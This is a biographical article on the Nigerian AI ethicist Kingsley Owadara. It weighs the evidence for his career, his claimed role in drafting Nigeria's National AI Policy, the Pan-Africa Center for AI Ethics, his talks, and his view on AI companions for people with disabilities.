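# Kingsley Owadara: career, the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics and public work

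## Education, early roles and Nigeria's national AI policy

Kingsley Owadara is a Nigerian AI ethicist with a background in law and computing. AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, including fairness, privacy, accountability and effects on people. Owadara works at the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics (the Center), a not-for-profit organisation, and speaks about AI ethics at conferences and on podcasts. He has also built a study app for law students, worked as a technology policy analyst and, by his own account, led one of the volunteer groups that drafted Nigeria's first National AI Policy. The policy work is the most significant of these, but there is little independent evidence for it.

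### The sources and their reliability

Most public information about Owadara's career comes from short speaker introductions. Two are biographies: Sessionize's *Kingsley Owadara*, on a platform that event organisers use to manage speakers, and PrivCon Nigeria's *Kingsley Owadara*, on a privacy conference's website. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and hosts rarely check them. A notice on the Sessionize page disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of anything a speaker provides. Where the two biographies agree, Owadara is probably the source for both.

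Neither biography is dated. Owadara's Sessionize profile describes the policy work in the past tense, which suggests that he wrote the passage after the drafting ended in March 2023. The PrivCon Nigeria profile mentions a congress in Sydney as a past event, so it must be later than November 2023. The word "currently" in an undated profile may also refer to a job that has since ended.

Safety 2023 Sydney's *Unleashing the power of the cutting-edge* (2023), the programme for a symposium on 29 November 2023, is stronger evidence because it is dated and comes from the event's organisers. It lists Owadara as "Tech Policy Analyst" at Tech Hive Advisory. The organisers had good reason to know who would be on the panel, and the date ties the job title to a particular month. The listing still falls some way short of proof, because the organisers very likely took the job title from Owadara without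 checking with the firm, and the programme doesn't show whether Owadara turned up.

The listing for Africa Tech Radio's *Conscience Computing* (2024), a podcast episode from 3 July 2024, describes Owadara as a "passionate advocate" with a background in law and computer engineering. Both phrases match his Sessionize profile almost word for word, so the producers probably copied them from a biography. The listing for Africa Tech Radio's *The Dark Side of AI* (2025) is more useful for a chronology because it links him to the Center on 15 April 2025. Owadara also prepared a slide deck, *AI & Academia*, under the Center's name.

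TechCabal, a technology news site that covers Africa, published a profile of Owadara in 2020 and quoted him in an article on AI regulation in 2023. Most of the facts in the profile come from Owadara, but a journalist chose the questions and wrote up his answers, including some unflattering ones.

### Training in law and computing

TechCabal published the profile, *Kinglsey Owadara’s LeGavel wants to help law school students*, on 18 November 2020 in a series about people in African technology. It does not mention AI. The student in the profile and the later AI ethicist share a name and an unusual combination of law and computer engineering, which seems enough to treat them as the same person.

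Owadara became interested in computers in junior secondary school, when his elder brother urged him to take a desktop publishing course. He then trained in computer engineering in Niger State, in central Nigeria, where he was at school. For the rest of his secondary education, he kept studying at the training centre, taught other teenagers in its holiday classes and helped with its clients.

The only computer engineering that TechCabal's reporter describes is practical training that Owadara took as a schoolboy, followed by more self-directed technical work at university. The phrase "a background in Law and Computer Engineering" in later biographies therefore doesn't necessarily mean two degrees. He may have added a formal qualification since, but nothing in the later profiles points to one.

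Owadara studied law at university but spent much of his time on graphic and web design, engineering and media with the technical team of a campus church group. He also taught others in the team and began taking on web development. He did no legal internships until after he had finished university. "There was nothing much to say about my career in law," he told TechCabal. He did serve as head of chambers, leading students in practice trials, and said this helped him get his first internship.

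By November 2020 Owadara was at the Nigerian Law School in Lagos, one of six campuses where law graduates who want to practise spend a further year before the bar examinations. The pandemic had closed the campuses that March, after about six of the roughly 20 weeks of classes. His class expected to return in January 2021 and sit the examinations in April. His university, the dates of his degree and his examination results are not on record, so the profile is not enough evidence to call him a barrister.

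He responded to the closure by launching LeGavel, an Android app, in October 2020, after at least seven months of work with remote volunteers. Former students who had passed the bar recorded short audio lessons, and current students could test themselves on multiple-choice questions for free. The lessons cost ₦250 a month, about half a US dollar at the time. When TechCabal's reporter spoke to him, 27 recordings were online, another 50 were in production and 27% of users were paying. The profile doesn't give the number of users, so that percentage is hard to interpret.

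Owadara funded the project with his own money and those subscriptions. He said he had spent six months looking for people to record lessons, but most of those who liked the idea backed out at the last minute. He had offered contributors a share of the revenue, but there was too little to share. He still hoped to extend the app to other subjects and let students sell their own courses on it, and said that 35 developers were willing to help. LeGavel does not appear in either of the later biographies.

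Owadara has not published an account of how he came to AI ethics. In November 2020 he was talking about bar examinations and podcasts. Within about two and a half years, if the biographies are right about the policy work, he was among the AI experts advising the Nigerian government. Technology policy may have been a natural choice for a law graduate who preferred building software to practising law, but that is a guess.

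### Technology policy, research and mentoring

The post at Tech Hive Advisory is the only one of Owadara's early roles with a firm date. PrivCon Nigeria's profile of Ridwan Oloyede, one of the firm's founders, describes Tech Hive as a technology policy advisory and research firm with a presence in Africa and Europe. Oloyede's work there covers data protection, regulation and AI governance, so a law graduate with technical training would have fitted in well.

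It is unclear how long Owadara stayed. The Sydney organisers listed him at the firm in late November 2023, but neither of his biographies includes the job. An undated staff page from Tech Hive Advisory lists twelve people, several of them policy analysts, but not Owadara. This is weak evidence against the Sydney listing, since the firm could have put up the page before he joined or after he left. He most likely worked there fairly briefly and left before April 2025, by which time Africa Tech Radio was introducing him under the Center's name. He may also have held both positions at once for a while.

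Everything else comes from Owadara's list on Sessionize, which gives no dates, so the roles below are grouped by type rather than listed chronologically.

He describes himself as "currently" a technology policy and research fellow at "Emerging Technology for Emerging Markets", which he also writes as "Emerging Technologies for Emerging Markets (E4E)". He also lists himself as a researcher at Mankind in Artificial Intelligence. The size and output of both organisations are unclear from his profile, and he names no publication from either post. It is also unclear whether the fellowship is a salaried research position or only a nominal affiliation.

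Owadara was a mentor for an AI community in Ghana and for the global hackathon of Teens in AI, an organisation that introduces teenagers to AI through short, supervised projects. According to the TechCabal profile, he had earlier taught other teenagers in Niger State and fellow students at university.

He also lists membership of Black in AI, an international network that works to increase the number of Black people in AI research, and of the "Coalition for Independent Research". The latter is probably the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the freedom of academics, journalists and civil society groups to study technology companies. Either membership indicates which causes Owadara supports and whom he might know, but is little evidence of what he has done, since hundreds of people join such networks.

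If the list is accurate, Owadara was active in several places at once and held no senior post in any of them. The exception is Nigeria's AI policy, on which Owadara claims to have led a team.

### How Nigeria drafted the National AI Policy

Nigeria took up AI policy later than some other African countries. Mauritius was the first to publish a national AI strategy, and Egypt launched one in 2021, according to TechCabal's *Where is Africa in the global conversation on regulating AI?* (2023). Nigeria had no policy specifically on AI, but its broader digital economy policy, published in 2019, led to the creation of a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.

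The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) was given the job of writing Nigeria's national AI policy and turned to outside volunteers. Imah (2023) described the process in *AI Deployment* on 8 March 2023, based on a speech that NITDA's director general, Inuwa Kashifu, had given to the volunteers the day before. NITDA issued a public call for expressions of interest on 11 August 2022 and received 351 applications. It chose 63 people, just under one in five, to form the Volunteer Expert Group. Imah gives no selection criteria. The figures come from NITDA, which was in a position to know them and had no obvious reason to get them wrong.

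The group first met on 19 October 2022 and divided itself by subject into seven clusters. In Kashifu's account the draft covered the same number of areas:

- education and research
- finance
- health
- media and telecommunications
- labour and productivity
- general and special issues
- security

Over the next 20 weeks or so, the volunteers held more than eight full-group meetings online and several smaller ones in between. At the last meeting, on 7 March 2023, Kashifu thanked them for a "robust draft policy". That was quick for volunteers writing a document that covers everything from hospitals to national security. The pace suggests that the draft sets out principles and priorities rather than detailed rules, though confirming this would require seeing the text.

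Kashifu's reasons for wanting a policy were close to Owadara's field. He told the group that AI might transform industries and help cure diseases, but that it also brought risks of bias, privacy violations and job losses. The policy was meant to let Nigeria benefit from AI while avoiding these harms, so the agency's brief to Owadara and his colleagues already included ethical questions.

### Did Owadara lead a cluster?

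The two biographies describe Owadara's part differently. Sessionize lists him as "Team Lead" of the "General Cluster", while the PrivCon Nigeria profile lists a "pivotal leadership role" in the "Ethics Cluster" in 2023.

"General Cluster" and "Ethics Cluster" are probably two names for the same group. The sixth area on NITDA's list is "General and Special Issues", which "General Cluster" seems to abbreviate. No area is titled "Ethics", but Kashifu said the sixth included building safe and responsible AI and making sure that Nigerian culture and values are visible online. "Ethics Cluster" may therefore describe what the group mostly talked about, or the part of its work that would most interest a privacy conference.

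The cluster may also have had a smaller ethics team, which would fit Kashifu's mention of meetings outside the main sessions, and Owadara may have led only that team. "Team Lead" is also a more definite claim than "a pivotal leadership role", which could describe a deputy or an energetic member. Still, the mismatch in names isn't a good reason to suspect that he invented the role, because someone making up a position would more likely have picked a title from the official list and stuck to it.

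The profile's date of 2023 is also slightly off, since the group began work in October 2022 and had finished by early March 2023. Owadara may have taken over the cluster partway through, or the profile's writer may have used the year the draft was completed.

Owadara's account lacks confirmation from anyone else. Imah did not name any of the 63 members or the cluster leads. Kashifu promised the volunteers that NITDA would send each of them a letter of commendation within about a week, so there should be a letter that could at least settle whether Owadara was a member. A list of contributors from NITDA would also settle that, and might show whether he led a cluster.

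Press coverage from that spring is at most weak evidence against the claim that Owadara helped draft Nigeria's AI policy. TechCabal quoted him on AI regulation on 26 May 2023, less than three months after the group's last meeting, and introduced him only as "an AI researcher". A reporter writing about African AI policy might have been expected to mention such a recent role, but reporters often shorten people's credentials, and Owadara may not have brought it up.

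It seems likely that Owadara was a member of the Volunteer Expert Group, and reasonably likely that he led all or part of its cluster on general and special issues. He has claimed membership under his own name on public websites, and NITDA or any of 62 colleagues could easily have contradicted him. His leadership is a little less certain, because "lead" can mean different things in volunteer groups.

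NITDA ran the policy project, and Owadara claims to have led one of its seven clusters. His full title on Sessionize, "Team Lead of Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Policy Development, General Cluster", could be misread to mean that he led the whole project. If the volunteers were divided evenly, his team had about nine people. Its subject was arguably the most important one for the ethics of the policy, but it is impossible to tell which sentences in the draft he or his team wrote.

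### What became of the draft

At the last meeting, Kashifu told the volunteers that NITDA's secretariat would take over the document and prepare it for publication. It evidently did not appear at once. In the same May 2023 article, TechCabal reported that Nigeria "currently doesn't have a national policy on AI". The article mentioned unfinished work elsewhere, such as Rwanda's strategy and the guidance that a Kenyan task force was preparing, but not Nigeria's draft, which suggests that few people outside the process knew about it.

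The government then drafted a second document, the National AI Strategy, in 2024 and published it in September 2025. Governments generally use a policy to set out principles and a strategy to explain how they will reach their goals, so the Strategy did not necessarily make the earlier policy redundant, but it is the document people now discuss. In *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, Adaramola cites the Strategy's governance proposals and various attempts at regulation as evidence that Nigeria strongly favours regulating AI. Adaramola is a technology policy analyst at Tech Hive Advisory, the position Owadara held in 2023.

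It is unclear how much of the volunteers' work survived in the Strategy. Coverage of Owadara's career does not indicate that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's federal cabinet, approved the 2023 draft, and it does not compare the draft's ethical provisions with the Strategy's. NITDA's officials had the draft a year before work on the Strategy began. It would be odd if they had ignored it, but this is only an inference, and it applies equally to all 63 volunteers. Owadara claims a part only in the 2023 draft, and neither biography credits him with any work on the Strategy.

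## The Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics, talks and public views

Owadara had been appearing in public as an AI ethicist at the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics for at least five months when the Nigerian government published its AI Strategy in September 2025. If his profiles are accurate, he had also spoken in Africa, Europe and Australia by then. His opinions are harder to find than records of his talks. Most are stated in a line or two of a biography, and only one, on AI companions for people with health conditions, is specific enough to dispute.

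### The Center

The fullest description of the Center is one sentence in Owadara's PrivCon Nigeria profile. According to the profile, the Center is a "dedicated not-for-profit organization" that wants people to develop and use AI in ways that put human values first. This approach, usually called "human-centred AI", roughly means that designers start from the needs of the people a system will affect, and that people keep the final say over important decisions.

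Owadara's job at the Center, according to the same profile, is to lead the drafting of ethical frameworks. An ethical framework turns broad principles into steps that a developer can follow and someone else can check. Under a principle of fairness, for example, a bank might have to test a loan-scoring system separately on men and women before using it. Neither Owadara nor the Center appears to have published a framework. The only document known to carry the Center's name is his slide deck on AI in academia. He may have drafted frameworks privately for partners or clients, but he names none.

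The Center also appears to have no website, and there is no public trace of other staff, a board or a funder. Its name varies between "Center" and "Centre" and between "Pan-Africa" and "Pan-african", so a search could easily miss a page. The profile is the only source for its not-for-profit status. Non-profits in Nigeria normally register with the Corporate Affairs Commission, so if the Center registered in Nigeria, an entry there would confirm its status and provide a date. The Center is most likely very small, perhaps Owadara and a few volunteers, as when he built his study app.

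The claim that Owadara founded the Center comes from TechCabal's *I asked ChatGPT for a hug*, an article about Nigerians who turn to chatbots for emotional support. TechCabal's *mental health* index page credits the article to Opeyemi Kareem and dates it 25 July 2025. Kareem calls Owadara "AI ethicist and founder". Both of his biographies call him only an "AI Ethicist" at the Center, which is slightly odd because founders rarely omit that title. Africa Tech Radio also called him only an "AI Ethicist" in April 2025, on a panel where two other guests appeared as an executive director and a team lead. Still, he probably did found the Center, alone or with others, since Kareem quoted him directly and probably got the title from him, and no one else is visibly credited as founder.

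No founding date for the Center is on record. The organisers of the Sydney congress listed Owadara under Tech Hive Advisory in November 2023, and the earliest dated listing to name the Center is for the radio panel of 15 April 2025. He may have founded it in the 16 months or so between the two, or earlier if he ran it alongside his job.

Two clues favour an early date within that period, though neither is strong. Owadara was on the programme of the PrivCon Nigeria conference on 3 April 2024. If the organisers put up his profile for that event, the Center already existed by then. The headline of his Sessionize profile also names the Center, but the text below does not mention it and lists a fellowship elsewhere as his current post. He may have written the text first and added the headline later. That would explain why Africa Tech Radio's producers, who seem to have borrowed from the text in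 July 2024, left the Center out. A start in early 2024 fits this evidence, but so would several other dates.

### Talks and broadcasts

Owadara's earliest known public comment on AI is the one on regulation that TechCabal printed in May 2023. Six months later he was on the programme of the 23rd World Congress on Safety and Health at Work in Sydney. His session, on the afternoon of 29 November 2023, was a symposium on new technology in the workplace, for which Safety 2023 Sydney listed seven speakers. The other six were:

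- Craig Tiley, chief executive of Tennis Australia
- Luke Anear, chief executive of SafetyCulture, a workplace software company
- Rod Maule, general manager of safety and wellbeing at Australia Post
- Masaki Nobuhiro, a safety engineer at Toyota
- Patricia Helen Rosen, a researcher at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health
- Marilyn Hubner, who managed a reference work on workplace safety for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety

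Owadara was the only speaker from an African organisation. The organisers planned to cover ChatGPT, wearable devices that collect data on workers, and cheap tools such as QR codes and online translation, which could bring safety training to small firms and developing countries. They also wanted to discuss how badly managed technology can harm workers, including through injuries, overload and distrust. Owadara's profile lists his subject as AI and workplace safety. The programme doesn't assign these topics to individual speakers, so it is unclear whether he discussed developing countries in particular.

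His next dated appearance was at PrivCon Nigeria 2024, held at the Civic Centre on Victoria Island, Lagos. The law firm Olumide Babalola LP convenes the conference each year and announced this second edition in TheNigeriaLawyer's *Lawal Pedro SAN, Lagos Attorney General, to Inaugurate PrivCon Nigeria 2024* (2024). The brochure, PrivCon Nigeria's *Privacy and Data Protection for All* (2024), lists Owadara as "AI Ethicist", apparently in a breakout session on privacy in insolvency and debt recovery. He may have been a panellist or the moderator. AI ethics is relevant to debt because lenders use automated systems to decide who gets credit and whom to chase for repayment.

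On 3 July 2024, Owadara was the guest on an Africa Tech Radio episode about unethical uses of AI. The producers' description includes their questions about privacy, bias, responsibility and liability for harm caused by AI systems, but not his answers.

He returned to the station on 15 April 2025 for the first part of a series on AI-powered fraud. Africa Tech Radio billed it as a discussion of voice cloning, identity theft, deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people) and social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or passwords). The harms ranged from online dating scams to child exploitation. PolicyLab Africa supported the episode, and its executive director, Charles Ikem, was on the panel. The other guests were Raymond Amumpaire, team lead at the organisation CAIEGA, and Judith Murungi, a 2024 "Rising Star in AI Ethics" of the network Women in AI. In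 their description of the episode, the producers wrote of an "urgent need for robust regulatory measures", which may or may not be Owadara's own view.

Two further talks have no date. Owadara's PrivCon Nigeria profile mentions one of them, a presentation at the "Sustainability AI Lab" in Bonn, presumably the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab. The talk may have been part of the lab's 2023 Sustainable AI conference, but the profile doesn't name the conference, so it could equally have been a workshop or seminar. The conference programmes might show whether he spoke there. If the profile dates from PrivCon 2024, he gave the talk before April of that year.

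The other is "AI for Smart City: Ethical Consideration", which he lists on Sessionize as a talk at "AI Summit, Kenya". A smart city uses sensors and data to run services such as traffic lights, electricity and policing. He gives no venue or organiser, and the summit's name is too general to identify the event.

### General views on AI

Owadara's broadest stated view is that people should develop and use AI for the common good. On Sessionize he adds that this means "considering the factors that make them ethical and socially responsible". Few people would disagree, partly because the statement is close to circular, since it amounts to making AI ethical by considering what makes it ethical. It is harder to apply when interests conflict. A city might catch more thieves with face recognition but reduce the privacy of everyone who walks past a camera, and both supporters and opponents could appeal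 to the common good. Owadara doesn't appear to have explained publicly how he would decide such a case.

His second view is more practical. According to his PrivCon Nigeria profile, he promotes a human-centred approach at every stage of an AI system's life, from design and training to deployment and everyday use. Training, in which a system learns from data, matters because users often can't fix errors made at that stage. If a speech-recognition system has learned mostly from American voices, it will misunderstand many Nigerian patients however carefully a hospital uses it. Use matters too, because a hospital can misuse a well-made system. This position is sound but common in AI ethics, so it reveals little about how Owadara differs from his colleagues.

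He also thinks Africa needs attention of its own. In both biographies he describes his work as focused on the continent, and on Sessionize he includes effects on communities and the environment as well as on individuals. He doesn't say which African conditions he has in mind, but they could include languages with little digital text, unreliable electricity or regulators with small budgets.

The Bonn talk comes closest to an example. Owadara's profile describes it as an argument for using AI in sustainable development in Africa. Researchers on sustainable AI also study the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes, but the summary of his talk mentions only the benefits, perhaps because it is one sentence long. He seems to want African countries to use AI more, with ethical safeguards, and neither biography suggests that he wants them to hold back.

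### AI companions for people with health conditions

Owadara's most specific view is in Kareem's article for TechCabal. Kareem begins with Tomi, a 23-year-old who was awake at one in the morning and told ChatGPT she just wanted a hug. Favour, also 23, first used the chatbot for her final-year project and went back to it while looking for work. Both women knew they were talking to a machine. Tomi was uncomfortable when it wrote that it was hugging her, but she returned the next day to tell it more. Kareem changed both women's names.

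According to Kareem, Owadara sees a different use for emotionally intelligent AI from the one people usually expect. He said that AI could be "made as a companion" for people with health problems and meet each person's particular needs, giving autistic and blind people as examples.

Tomi and Favour were using a general-purpose product for comfort, and nobody had designed it for them or decided what it should achieve. Owadara's companion would serve people with a known condition, and "made as" suggests that someone would build it for that purpose. Such a product is easier to judge, just as a developer can test whether an app reads a medicine label correctly to a blind user. Testing whether a chatbot has helped a lonely graduate is much harder, because a person can feel comforted at the time and be no better off a year later.

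His two examples involve different needs, however. A blind user mainly needs accurate descriptions, which require little emotional intelligence, and apps that describe photographs aloud already exist. An autistic user might want help judging the tone of a message or rehearsing a difficult conversation, which would require some grasp of emotion. Many autistic people would also reject the label "health challenge". Kareem quotes only one sentence from Owadara, who may have drawn these distinctions in the interview.

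The best support for his idea in the article comes from Ore, a writer in Lagos in her twenties who has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She felt brushed off when a therapist advised her to practise mindfulness. ChatGPT gave her a structured plan for coping with ADHD, which she found more supportive than a 30-minute online consultation. This is one person's account, and she was using an ordinary chatbot, but it helped her by giving practical advice for a particular condition.

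Jeffery Otoibhi, a medical doctor and AI researcher, is more doubtful about what chatbots can offer. He divides empathy into three layers: cognitive (recognising what someone feels), emotional (feeling it with them) and motivational (offering advice or encouragement). He thinks chatbots do well at the cognitive and motivational layers but have no emotional empathy, because they work from statistical patterns in their training data, which can't supply it. This is a serious objection to treating ChatGPT as a friend, but it matters less for Owadara's proposal, since an app can read a letter aloud to a blind person without sharing their feelings.

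Otoibhi also argues, more awkwardly for Owadara, that a chatbot generalises over everybody's data and so tends to respond to the most frequent emotion in it, which makes its understanding generic. Autistic people are a minority whose reactions may differ from the average, so a companion that assumes average reactions would fail the users Owadara had in mind. Otoibhi probably overstates the problem, because chatbots also respond to what a user has just told them, as Ore found. But his argument is a good reason to test any such companion with autistic people.

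Ajibade, another expert in the article, says that AI "can only augment our current situation; it cannot replace psychologists". Owadara didn't claim that it could. A companion for a blind person would do a job that psychologists don't do, so the two positions are compatible unless Owadara also meant his companion to provide therapy.

The strongest warning is from Boluwatife Owodunni, a mental health counsellor who used to work as a therapist in Nigeria. She accepts that AI is filling a gap, since most people who could get therapy there were wealthy. But she fears that it encourages secrecy. Someone who tells only a chatbot about their depression never finds out that friends might be sympathetic, and the stigma survives. She also expects heavy use to weaken people's empathy and social skills. The worry about secrecy applies only partly to Favour, who had people to talk to and recorded private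 voice notes before ChatGPT, so the chatbot seems to have replaced another solitary habit. For Owadara's companion, the risk would depend on whether it helped disabled users deal with other people or became a reason for others to leave them alone with it.

Privacy is another problem, and none of the experts in the article addresses it. Favour had thought about what else ChatGPT might do with her confessions and decided she didn't care. Tomi looks away from the disclaimers. A companion designed around a medical condition would collect even more sensitive information, often from people who depend on it too much to stop using it. The kind of ethical framework Owadara is supposed to write would have to cover this.

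For many Nigerians, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional mental health care. Nigeria has fewer than 300 psychiatrists for more than 240 million people, according to The World's *In Nigeria, artificial intelligence is plugging the mental health care gap*, a radio report from February 2026. That is at least 800,000 people for each psychiatrist, and most psychiatrists work in cities. The figure leaves out psychologists and counsellors, so it overstates the shortage of people to talk to, but a poor family in a village would still have little chance of seeing a professional.

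Some organisations have responded with chatbots that offer emotional support and help patients find other services. These are closer to Owadara's idea than ChatGPT is, because their makers designed them for a chosen purpose and group of users. Taiwo James Obindo of the Association of Psychiatrists in Nigeria told The World that these chatbots also have flaws. Those flaws could do more harm in Nigeria than in a country with a well-staffed health service, because Nigeria has so few doctors to take over when a chatbot gives bad advice.

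### Latest evidence of Owadara's work

Kareem's article of 25 July 2025 is the most recent dated evidence of Owadara's activities. No post, talk or statement of his from 2026 has been found. The radio panel and the TechCabal article are the only dated items that connect him with the Center, and they are barely three months apart. It is unclear whether the Center is still active. He may well have continued his work, since small organisations often publish little online and programmes for local events aren't always published.
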